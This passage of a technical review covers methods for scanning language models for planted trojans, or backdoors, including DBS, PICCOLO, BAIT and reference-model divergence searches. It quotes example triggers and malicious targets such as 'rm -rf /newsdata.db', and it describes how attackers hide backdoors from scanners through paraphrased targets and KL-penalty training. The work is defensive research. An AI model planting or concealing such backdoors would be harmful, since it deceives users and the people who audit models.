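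But that forward pass and the backward pass take roughly 70 times as much compute per token as in BERT, and the search repeats both hundreds of times on every prompt. This is still feasible for one target, but not for $128{,}000^k$ targets.

The mixture weights for a point inside the convex hull also become more ambiguous. LLaMA3-8B's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, and a mixture's weights can change in more than 120,000 independent directions without changing the embedding, compared with about 30,000 in BERT.

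### Searching for the trigger and target together

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid listing the possible target responses by searching for the trigger and the target response together. They reasoned that the real trigger should make the model give the same response to every prompt, so a scanner could look for a trigger with that effect and record the response.

The search works in phases, one for each target token. In phase $j$, it minimises

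$$\sum_{x\neq x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_j(x\oplus t)\,\|\,P_j(x'\oplus t)\big) \;+\; \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} -\log P(\hat a_i \mid x\oplus t,\;\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{i-1})$$

Here $P_j(x\oplus t)$ is the model's distribution for the next token after prompt $x$ and the target tokens found so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, so the first term pushes the predictions for different prompts towards the same next token. The scanner then adds the most probable token to the target as $\hat a_j$. The second term keeps earlier target tokens probable while the search adjusts the trigger for the new one.

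This was hard to optimise. For the model with the animal-cruelty target, whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky", the team ran ten phases of 100 steps with DBS and three other methods. The loss jumped up and down, especially between phases, and ended at around 4.5 for all four methods, whereas the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

They then tested the approach on 122 open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They had fine-tuned 110 of these themselves, half with a composite trojan and half without, and the other 12 came from TrojAI. The first two columns convert their precision and recall on the 110 models into counts, and the last two are averages that include the TrojAI models:

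| Scanner | Trojans caught, out of 55 | False alarms, out of 55 | ROC-AUC | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 54 | 1 | 0.98 | 794 |
| DBS | 39 | 21 | 0.64 | 1,135 |
| Adapted GBDA | 41 | 23 | 0.62 | 977 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 1,903 |

BAIT, the team's new scanner, does not look for a trigger. DBS and GBDA, the two methods that relax tokens, did only slightly better than the method that replaces whole tokens. On two groups of ten LLaMA models, DBS flagged every model, clean or trojaned. This is consistent with the weakness of the objective, since a clean model can also respond uniformly if the inserted text tells it what to write.

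The ROC-AUC values may understate how well DBS ranked the models. Shen and colleagues say they calculated ROC-AUC from the raw scores, but each DBS value matches what the yes-or-no verdicts alone would give. A better threshold might have helped, although they report that other thresholds did not.

A more important limit of the comparison is that every older scanner had to find the target as well as the trigger. The comparison shows that this joint search fails, but not how well DBS would find a trigger if the defender already knew the target. The team argues that finding the trigger alone would still be hard, because it has to work on many prompts and control many output tokens in turn.

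### Keeping the list of labels

The search has target classes to work with when people use an LLM as a classifier, for instance by asking "Is this review positive or negative?" *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers in this setting, using only real tokens. The method starts with the best single tokens, adds a token to each, keeps the best pairs, and then extends those to triples in the same way.

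The main difficulty is separating trigger words from words that naturally favour a label. For example, "magnificent" makes any good model more likely to label a review "positive". Li and colleagues first blacklist such words. They give each token to the model before fine-tuning and discard it if the probability of "positive" exceeds 0.8 or that of "negative" exceeds 0.65. This removes about 3,000 tokens for each label.

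A blacklist like this will miss some words, so they add a penalty that they call implicit blacklisting. For a candidate trigger $z$ and target label $y$, they minimise

$$L_y(z) = M_y(z) + \lambda K_y(z)$$

The first term, $M_y(z)$, is the probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, averaged over clean reviews from the other class. It is negative when the candidate usually flips the answer. The second term, $K_y(z)$, is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal vector for the candidate and its vectors for clean reviews with the target label. A word like "magnificent" should have a vector similar to those of positive reviews and so get a high penalty, while a neutral trigger word should not.

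The penalty is very strong because $\lambda$ is set to 40. A difference of 0.05 in similarity counts as much as moving every review from full confidence in the correct answer to full confidence in a wrong one. The trigger's ranking still changed little over a wide range of $\lambda$ values.

The test used ten copies of Flan-T5-small, five of them trojaned with "Tell me seriously", the same phrase as in *CSO-LLM*. For three of these, Li and colleagues mislabelled between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the negative reviews. For the other two, they added the phrase to 5 or 7 per cent of the positive reviews without changing any labels. The trigger worked on at least 98 per cent of negative reviews in every trojaned model.

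"Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five models. The full phrase ranked first among three-token candidates in one model and second in another. In *CSO-LLM*, which ranked inputs by label probability alone, "seriously" had come only 830th. Penalising natural associations therefore seems to matter more here than the choice between relaxed and real tokens. Some natural words still ranked highly despite the penalty, including the Romanian "sănătos" (healthy), but none appeared in the best two-token phrases.

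To detect a trojan, the method compares the two labels by how many reviews the best candidate triggers flip and how confidently. These measures separated the five combinations of model and label that had a trojan from the 15 that did not. However, the team seems to have drawn the boundary after seeing the results, and all five trojans used the same phrase.

The method would need a lot of compute on a larger model. With 30,000 tokens and 20 candidates kept at each stage, it tests about five million phrases per label. If it runs each phrase on all 50 reviews, it needs about 240 million runs of a model with under 100 million parameters. It would also be difficult to apply to open-ended responses, since both blacklists depend on knowing which answer a word might naturally favour. Li and colleagues leave that case to future work.

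### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target) relies on a side effect of how LLMs learn. During poisoned training, the model learns to produce the target after the trigger, but also to predict each target token from the ones before it. If the defender supplies the beginning of the target, the model may continue it even without the trigger.

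Suppose that 1 per cent of training responses contain the target "Click <malicious_url> for more information", and that clean responses start with "Click" once in 10,000 cases. Then 99 per cent of the training responses that start with "Click" are poisoned. A model that follows these frequencies will probably write the rest of the target after seeing "Click".

BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Choose a token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the response to each of 20 clean prompts.
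2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the response. If a few are close, look one step ahead from each of the top five and keep the one with the most confident continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, abandon this first token.
4. Continue until the model ends the text or it reaches 20 tokens.
5. Repeat for every first token, and flag the model if the best text has an average token probability above 0.9.

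The defender only has to list possible first tokens, so the work grows in proportion to $|V|$ instead of $|V|^k$. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

Step 3 matters because 20 prompts give a noisy average. In one trojaned model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most probable token would have produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a score of 0.37. BAIT looked one token further and selected "have", because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

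BAIT measures the spread in step 3 by entropy. It looks ahead when the entropy is between 0.5 and 1, and gives up when it is above 1. Shen and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65 for the words after "We". But under their formula with natural logarithms, a distribution whose largest probability is 0.26 has an entropy of at least 1.35, so BAIT should have given up. The code may scale the entropy differently, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check.

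### Why the target gives itself away

Shen and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on $Q(j)$, the average probability of the $j$-th target token after the earlier ones:

$$Q(j) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2j/k}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(j-1)/k} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/k}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned training examples. The model gives the whole target an average probability of $\alpha$ when the trigger is present, and gives the correct response an average probability of $\beta$ on clean examples. For a LLaMA3-8B model with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $k = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

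The proof is weaker than it looks because it treats the trigger as present with probability $\varepsilon$, as if the model could not see the prompt. BAIT's prompts contain no trigger, and a model could in principle learn to continue the target only when the trigger is present. Experiments on four models confirmed that they did not learn this, but the proof does not establish it.

The last term in the denominator also spreads the probability of a wrong token evenly over the vocabulary, although real responses often start with the same few words. In the earlier example, if one clean response in 50 started with "We", only about a third of the responses starting with "We" would be poisoned. This helps explain why BAIT had trouble with the kidnapping message.

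The bound also falls when poisoned examples are rare. If they make up one in a million examples instead of one in 100, with the other values unchanged, the bound for the second token drops from 0.94 to 0.39. Shen and colleagues mainly studied trojans planted during fine-tuning, with between 1 and 10 per cent of the data poisoned. Trojans planted during pre-training, when a model learns from a vast collection of web text, could be much harder to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) cites evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a trojan even in large models, so their share of the data may be tiny.

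### How well BAIT works

BAIT made two mistakes on the 122 open models. It was correct on all 20 of the larger models in the test, which had up to 70 billion parameters, and on eight models built to test four newer attacks. The trojaned models among those eight scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57.

The team also poisoned three closed OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly, including the command "rm -rf /newsdata.db". A defender can see from a recovered target what the attacker wanted, but BAIT does not recover the trigger. A search like DBS would then need to run for only that target, but Shen and colleagues do not report trying this.

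BAIT's scanning time increased with vocabulary size. It took 290 seconds on LLaMA2-7B (32,000 tokens), 1,013 seconds on LLaMA3-8B (about 128,000) and 2,395 seconds on Gemma-7B (256,000). Among the larger models, the slowest scan took about an hour and a half.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call "sequence lock", in which a trojaned LLM produces its target with unusually high and consistent confidence. But a clean model can also produce text with high confidence. If it has memorised a software licence, for example, it may complete the licence almost word for word when given the opening. A score based on predictability could wrongly flag the licence as an attacker's target, especially in models that write code, where much ordinary text is predictable.

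An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the target tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the target through clean responses, so that the model learned not to continue from them. With 20 per cent of the training data poisoned and another 20 per cent altered in this way, the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The trigger's ASR was still 91 per cent, but the model performed a third worse on clean prompts and produced the target without the trigger on 9 per cent of prompts.

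Rewording the target was less costly. The team trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!" instead of one fixed sentence:

| Data poisoned | Paraphrases | Trigger success rate | BAIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

BAIT missed both trojans that worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider these less harmful, but an attacker may be able to retry until the attack works, as with the weaker classifier triggers. BAIT recovered a recognisable version of the message from all four models, so a person reading its output could have noticed the trojans that the threshold missed.

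### Scanning without a gradient search

Other recent scanners also avoid optimising a trigger. *ICLScan* tests models that the defender can reach only through an online service, by placing targeted examples in the prompt. According to the *ICLScan* paper, most earlier defences need either access to the weights or a reconstruction of the trigger that takes a lot of computation.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, describes a scanner based on the observation that trojaned LLMs tend to memorise their poisoned training data. The scanner uses memory-extraction techniques to recover some of this data, which may include the trigger. It then looks for the unusual output probabilities and attention patterns that a trigger causes in a trojaned model. The scanner needs no gradients and no advance knowledge of the trigger or target.

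This approach replaces the hardest part of the search, in which DBS has to narrow a mixture of 128,000 tokens down to the right phrase. Extraction starts instead with text that the model has produced. But it depends on memorisation, so it could fail on a model that has learned the trojan without memorising the examples.

### TrojAI's language-model rounds

TrojAI's results for LLMs conflict. In the April 2024 round, which used LLaMA2-7B models, BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. The Purdue team says in the final report that BAIT repeated this score on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without tuning. A team from SRI International, a research institute, also reached 1.00, with a slightly better cross-entropy (0.28, against 0.32 for BAIT).

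But the set had only 12 models, which Reese and colleagues considered too few for their analysis of what makes a trojan hard to detect. A scanner that misclassified one model in five would still get all 12 right about 7 per cent of the time.

In the October 2024 round, which used models trained to follow instructions, the submitted detectors had a ROC-AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1, so they performed close to chance and were overconfident.

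Reese and colleagues call LLMs a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. This is a fair description of a search that tries every target, or of the joint search for trigger and target, but it is too strong as a claim about all detection. BAIT scans LLaMA3-8B in about 17 minutes, and an abstract trigger shouldn't be an obstacle in itself, because BAIT doesn't search for the trigger.

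The search needs a target with fairly fixed wording, which some trojans lack. The final report describes a LLaMA2 model trained on human preference data that an attacker had tampered with. The model refused to help with robbing a bank, but agreed when the prompt ended with "CalatheaOrnata". The trigger was meant to produce a harmful answer to any request, so the text would be different each time. In another example, the words "thick" and "seriously" made versions of Gemma-2 condescending.

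A defender could search for a trigger that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", as many harmful answers do. This would restore a short, known target and make a relaxed search practical again. But attackers already use optimised prompts to get harmful answers from models without trojans, so finding such a trigger would not show that anyone had planted it.

The final report also warns of natural trojans in LLMs, but notes that very few researchers have studied them. Its experiments in this area examine how attention changes in deliberately poisoned models, so they don't measure how often a scanner would find a natural trigger in a clean LLM.

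## Comparing a suspect model with a clean reference

A trigger search on a single model can't distinguish a planted word from an ordinary insult, since both can flip the label. The defender can separate them by testing both words on a reference model they believe to be clean. The insult should flip the label in both models, while the planted word should flip it only in the suspect model.

### The clean models in PICCOLO and DBS

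Both scanners can use a reference in this way. PICCOLO's loss has an optional fourth term, with a weight of 0.5, that penalises words that also flip the predictions of a clean model for the same dataset. DBS includes a clean model only in its sentiment searches, and Shen and colleagues give no formula or weight for it.

Neither team measured the effect of the clean model separately. The ablations in both papers and their appendices remove other parts of the scanners, and Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether their published results used the optional term. Both threat models also assume the defender has only the suspect model and some clean text, so a clean model is an extra resource. Other researchers could use the code from PurduePAML to test PICCOLO with and without the term.

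The missing test also affects the comparison between DBS and other methods. On the round 6 test set, DBS was ten percentage points more accurate than universal adversarial triggers. Shen and colleagues don't make clear whether they also gave the other methods the clean model. If they didn't, some of that lead may have come from the clean model rather than the changing temperature.

### Searching for disagreement

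Disagreement between the two models can also be the main objective of a search. Let $f$ be the suspect, $g$ the reference and $\tilde t$ a relaxed trigger, made of probability distributions over tokens. The search is then

$$\max_{\tilde t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\, D\big(f(x\oplus\tilde t),\, g(x\oplus\tilde t)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how much two output distributions differ. A simple choice is the total variation distance,

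$$D(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\ell |p_\ell - q_\ell|$$

which is 0 when the models give every label the same probability, and 1 when each is certain of a different label.

Suppose a defender tests three words on two sentiment classifiers. The defender inserts "awful" into positive reviews, the planted word "cromulent" into negative ones, and the neutral word "table" into either. The second and third columns give the probability that each model assigns to the wrong label.

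| Word | Suspect | Reference | Loss in the suspect alone | PICCOLO's first and fourth terms | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.54 | 0.01 |
| cromulent | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| table | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.51 | 3.53 | 0.01 |

The suspect's own loss is almost the same for "awful" and "cromulent". PICCOLO's extra term separates them, and so does the total variation.

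But PICCOLO's two terms still score "awful" above "table". When the two models are equally confident, this happens at any weight below 1, because flipping the suspect's label raises the score more than flipping the reference's label lowers it. The search would therefore be drawn to a word like "awful" even if the suspect were clean. PICCOLO then measures the word's attack success rate (ASR) in the suspect alone, where "awful" could easily pass. The reference helps a planted word outscore a natural one, but doesn't by itself stop the scanner from flagging a clean model. Under total variation, "awful" scores no better than "table".

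### Why the target can stay unknown

Total variation can also be written as

$$D(p,q) = \max_A \big[p(A) - q(A)\big]$$

where $A$ is any set of labels and $p(A)$ is their total probability. If the defender names a target label $\ell$ in advance, $A$ contains only that label and the score is $p_\ell - q_\ell$. PICCOLO's first and fourth terms push the same two probabilities in the same directions, up in the suspect and down in the reference, although they use logarithms and give the reference half the weight. They are in effect a version of the general objective with a known target.

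If no target is named, the best set $A$ is all the labels that are more probable under the suspect model than under the reference. The sum of absolute differences finds this set automatically. For the first token of an LLM's response, one sum over the vocabulary replaces a separate search for each possible token.

The average over prompts also doesn't require the same answer to each prompt. The search could therefore cover a trojan that makes a model comply with any harmful request, even though the model's responses would differ between prompts. To look only for a fixed message, the defender could average each model's distributions over the prompts before comparing the models.

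A trojan that changes only later tokens in a response is harder to find. For example, a coding model might begin a program normally and insert a security hole on the tenth line. The defender would have to compare the models at every position of a response written by the suspect model, and that response changes as the trigger changes. Choosing the response's tokens is also discrete, so it has no gradient. The defender could keep a response fixed for several optimisation steps and then generate a new one, but the search would be slower and noisier.

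DBS could use the objective with few changes. DBS needs to know what loss counts as success, and total variation has a known maximum of 1. It could therefore minimise $1-D$ and lower the temperature whenever this value falls below its bound. A suitable bound would be harder to choose for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence because it has no upper limit.

When comparing two classifiers, the defender should also use only texts on which the models agree before the candidate trigger is inserted. Two sentiment classifiers that are each 80 per cent accurate can disagree on as many as 40 per cent of texts even without a trigger.

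### Clean models that disagree

Mixtures of tokens cause more trouble here than in an ordinary search. For example, with the earlier vocabulary of A, B and C at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) and no planted token, the suspect might change its label when both coordinates exceed 1, and the reference when both exceed 1.5. The models agree on all three tokens, because none of them flips either model. But the mixture (1.2, 1.2) flips only the suspect, so the search finds the strongest possible disagreement even though both models are clean.

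Classifiers trained on similar data should tend to agree on real text, but nothing in that training makes them agree at points inside the convex hull that correspond to no word. The search objective favours any point where the two classifiers differ, including these.

The DBS ablation is weak evidence that a reference doesn't solve this problem. Without temperature scaling, DBS raised at least as many false alarms on sentiment models as on the other two tasks, even though only the sentiment searches used a clean model, assuming that Shen and colleagues kept it for the ablation. The defender would still need to lower the temperature and then test real tokens in both models.

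Real tokens can make clean models disagree too. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for inputs on which two copies of the same model gave different outputs. One copy used the 16-bit format BF16 and the other used FP16, so they differed only in how they rounded numbers. The method, PrecisionDiff, used gradients from both copies and succeeded in 68.0 per cent of cases on Llama-2-7B, compared with 8.0 per cent for a standard gradient search that used only one copy.

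The search was much better at finding disagreements with gradients from two models than with gradients from one, which is encouraging. Using two models took 9.97 seconds per step instead of 5.31 and required a second graphics processor. But there was no trojan to find. If rounding alone can produce so many disagreements, one input on which two models differ is very weak evidence that someone has tampered with either. A planted trigger should at least cause the same kind of disagreement on many prompts, including some the search didn't use.

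The two models also need to receive the same text. A relaxed trigger consists of weights on one model's tokens, and these weights have no direct meaning in a model with a different vocabulary. PICCOLO's word vectors offer a way around this. The defender could keep one distribution $x$ over a shared list of words and give each model its own word-to-token matrix and embedding table:

$$e_k^f = x\,W_k^f M^f, \qquad e_k^g = x\,W_k^g M^g$$

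$e_k^f$ and $e_k^g$ are the embeddings that the suspect and the reference receive in slot $k$. Each model would split the word in its own way, and gradients from both would update the same weights. The search would still be limited to words on the list.

### Choosing the reference

The clean models in PICCOLO and DBS do the same task as the suspect, but they don't need to share its training history. Comparing the suspect with such a model rules out words like "awful", but not a natural trigger that only the suspect has. The comparison can also miss a planted word that happens to be a natural trigger in the clean model.

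Li and colleagues object that a defender who has a clean model for the task could use that model instead. This objection is hard to answer if the two models are equally good, but it is weaker when the suspect model is more accurate or covers more cases than the reference.

Comparing the suspect with its parent, the model it was fine-tuned from, gives a narrower comparison. The two normally share a tokeniser and most of what they learned in pre-training, so an odd association that was already in the parent cancels out. This leaves the effect of fine-tuning, including any trojan planted at that stage. The parent usually can't replace the suspect, because it can't do the suspect's task.

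Comparing a suspect model with a clean reference suits generative models better than classifiers. A parent LLM and its fine-tuned version both give probabilities for the next token, but an ordinary pre-trained BERT model has no sentiment labels to compare. The defender would first have to fine-tune BERT into a clean sentiment classifier to use as the reference.

Even when both models are LLMs, the parent can be the wrong reference. Suppose the suspect is a chatbot and its parent was not trained to follow instructions. Inserting "answer only with the word banana" makes the chatbot write "banana", while the parent may continue the text differently. The divergence is then close to 1, even though the chatbot is doing what its developers intended. A clean chatbot trained from the same parent would be a better reference.

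Comparing the models will not reveal a trojan that the reference shares. If an attacker poisoned the parent and the trojan survived fine-tuning, the trigger changes both models and scores near zero. Two models with different parents can also inherit a trojan from the same public dataset. Reese and colleagues call it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. A reference from an unrelated source is less likely to share the trojan, but it will also differ from the suspect model in more ways that are unrelated to any trojan.

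### Differences from honest fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally changes a model, so a defender needs to know how much change to expect. Khilar (2026) ran into this problem in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which compares suspect models with their parents using only the weights. The method ranks tokens by how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each one. But the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same parent had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking had nothing to do with a trojan.

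Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes:

$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $s_v$ is the score of token $v$ in the suspect, and $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean models. Without this step, the method recovered nothing. With it, the highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojans tested on two small language models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

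A search for divergence could make a similar correction. If $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are clean fine-tunes of the parent $g$, the score of a trigger $t$ could be

$$S(t) = D_t(f,g) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_t(h_i,g)$$

where $D_t$ is the average divergence with $t$ inserted. The "banana" instruction would then score low if the clean fine-tunes were also chatbots. With five of them, each step would involve seven models, which would need about 112 GB for the weights alone if each had eight billion parameters stored at 16 bits. It would be cheaper to search with two models and test only the best candidates on the others.

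The defender also needs a threshold for the final score. They can run the whole search on each clean fine-tune and flag the suspect if it scores higher than all of them. With five comparable clean models, a clean suspect would score highest one time in six by chance. Reducing this to one in 20 would take 19 clean models. Khilar found that five were enough for the weight comparison, but that method could use them to correct every token separately.

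Differences in training can also make the threshold unreliable. Khilar's uncorrected detection statistic flagged two of six clean models because their training recipe didn't match that of the comparison models. Rescaling each model's weight change to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms without missing any trojans. Output divergence has no equally simple correction, so the clean fine-tunes should be similar to the suspect in how much and what type of training they received.

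A large divergence may also be harmless. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) took responses to ordinary chatbot prompts and looked for the positions where two models disagreed most. It scored each position by the KL divergence divided by the sum of the two models' entropies, to avoid places where both were just uncertain. Most of the differences were low-level details, such as how the models wrote mathematical notation or headings. A trigger search could similarly end at a phrase that makes the suspect model use a different heading style. If the phrase changes the first token every time, its divergence can be as high as that of a trigger for malicious text, and somebody would have to read the outputs to tell them apart.

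### How much experiments have tested

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have optimised relaxed triggers for divergence between a fine-tuned language model and its parent, and then measured how many planted trojans this finds. The case for using this method on LLMs is therefore inferred from related work. According to Khilar, the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest in recovering triggers from language models, listed differences between the original and fine-tuned models as a possible basis for an objective, but did not test one. The gradient methods in that contest had a recall of about 0.16, similar to guessing random sentences.

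Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, come closest. They study trojans in retrievers, models that find documents for an LLM to read. One of their detection tests searches over soft tokens for a trigger that shifts the suspect retriever's output as much as possible, minus half the shift in a clean reference:

$$\max_{\tilde t}\; \Delta_f(\tilde t) - 0.5\,\Delta_g(\tilde t)$$

This differs slightly from looking for disagreement, because a natural word that shifts both retrievers by 2 gets a score of 1, the same as a planted word that shifts only the suspect by 1. The paper is mainly about how an attacker can hide a trojan, and Xu and colleagues report that their concealment method weakened several detectors, including one modelled on PICCOLO.

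*Diff Mining* (2026) describes two other methods that compare models without searching for an input. Activation Difference Lens averages the differences between the models' internal activations on a reference text, and uses the average to find tokens related to the fine-tuning. Logit Diff Amplification exaggerates the differences between the models' token scores as the suspect model generates text, which makes rare behaviours more frequent. These methods could miss a trojan that has no visible effect until its trigger appears, whereas an input search is meant to supply the trigger.

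*Diff Mining* also cites an argument that models with narrow fine-tuning are unrealistically easy to examine. The same would apply to tests of a divergence search. If a model was fine-tuned only to plant a trojan, there are few harmless differences for the search to find instead. A fair test would use models that had also learned a broad range of ordinary skills during fine-tuning.

An attacker would have trouble hiding the divergence at the trigger itself. If the suspect model gives the target class a probability of 0.9 and a clean reference gives it 0.01, the total variation distance between their outputs is at least 0.89, however the attacker trained the suspect model. Comparing weights offers no such guarantee. When Khilar added the weight comparison's statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the comparison no longer recovered the trigger, although the trojan still worked every time.

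But the attacker can make the trigger hard for the search to reach. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trained models with hidden behaviours in a way that would do this. Each model learned its hidden behaviour on inputs with the real trigger. On inputs with no trigger or an incorrect one, a KL penalty kept its outputs close to the parent model's. The penalty weighted inputs with no trigger five times as heavily as inputs with an incorrect one.

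A model trained with a penalty on incorrect triggers should differ little from its parent except at the trigger, which would make the trigger stand out once the search had found it. But the penalty also removes much of the divergence between the two models that could guide the search to the trigger. SOS training weakens the gradient in classifiers in a similar way.
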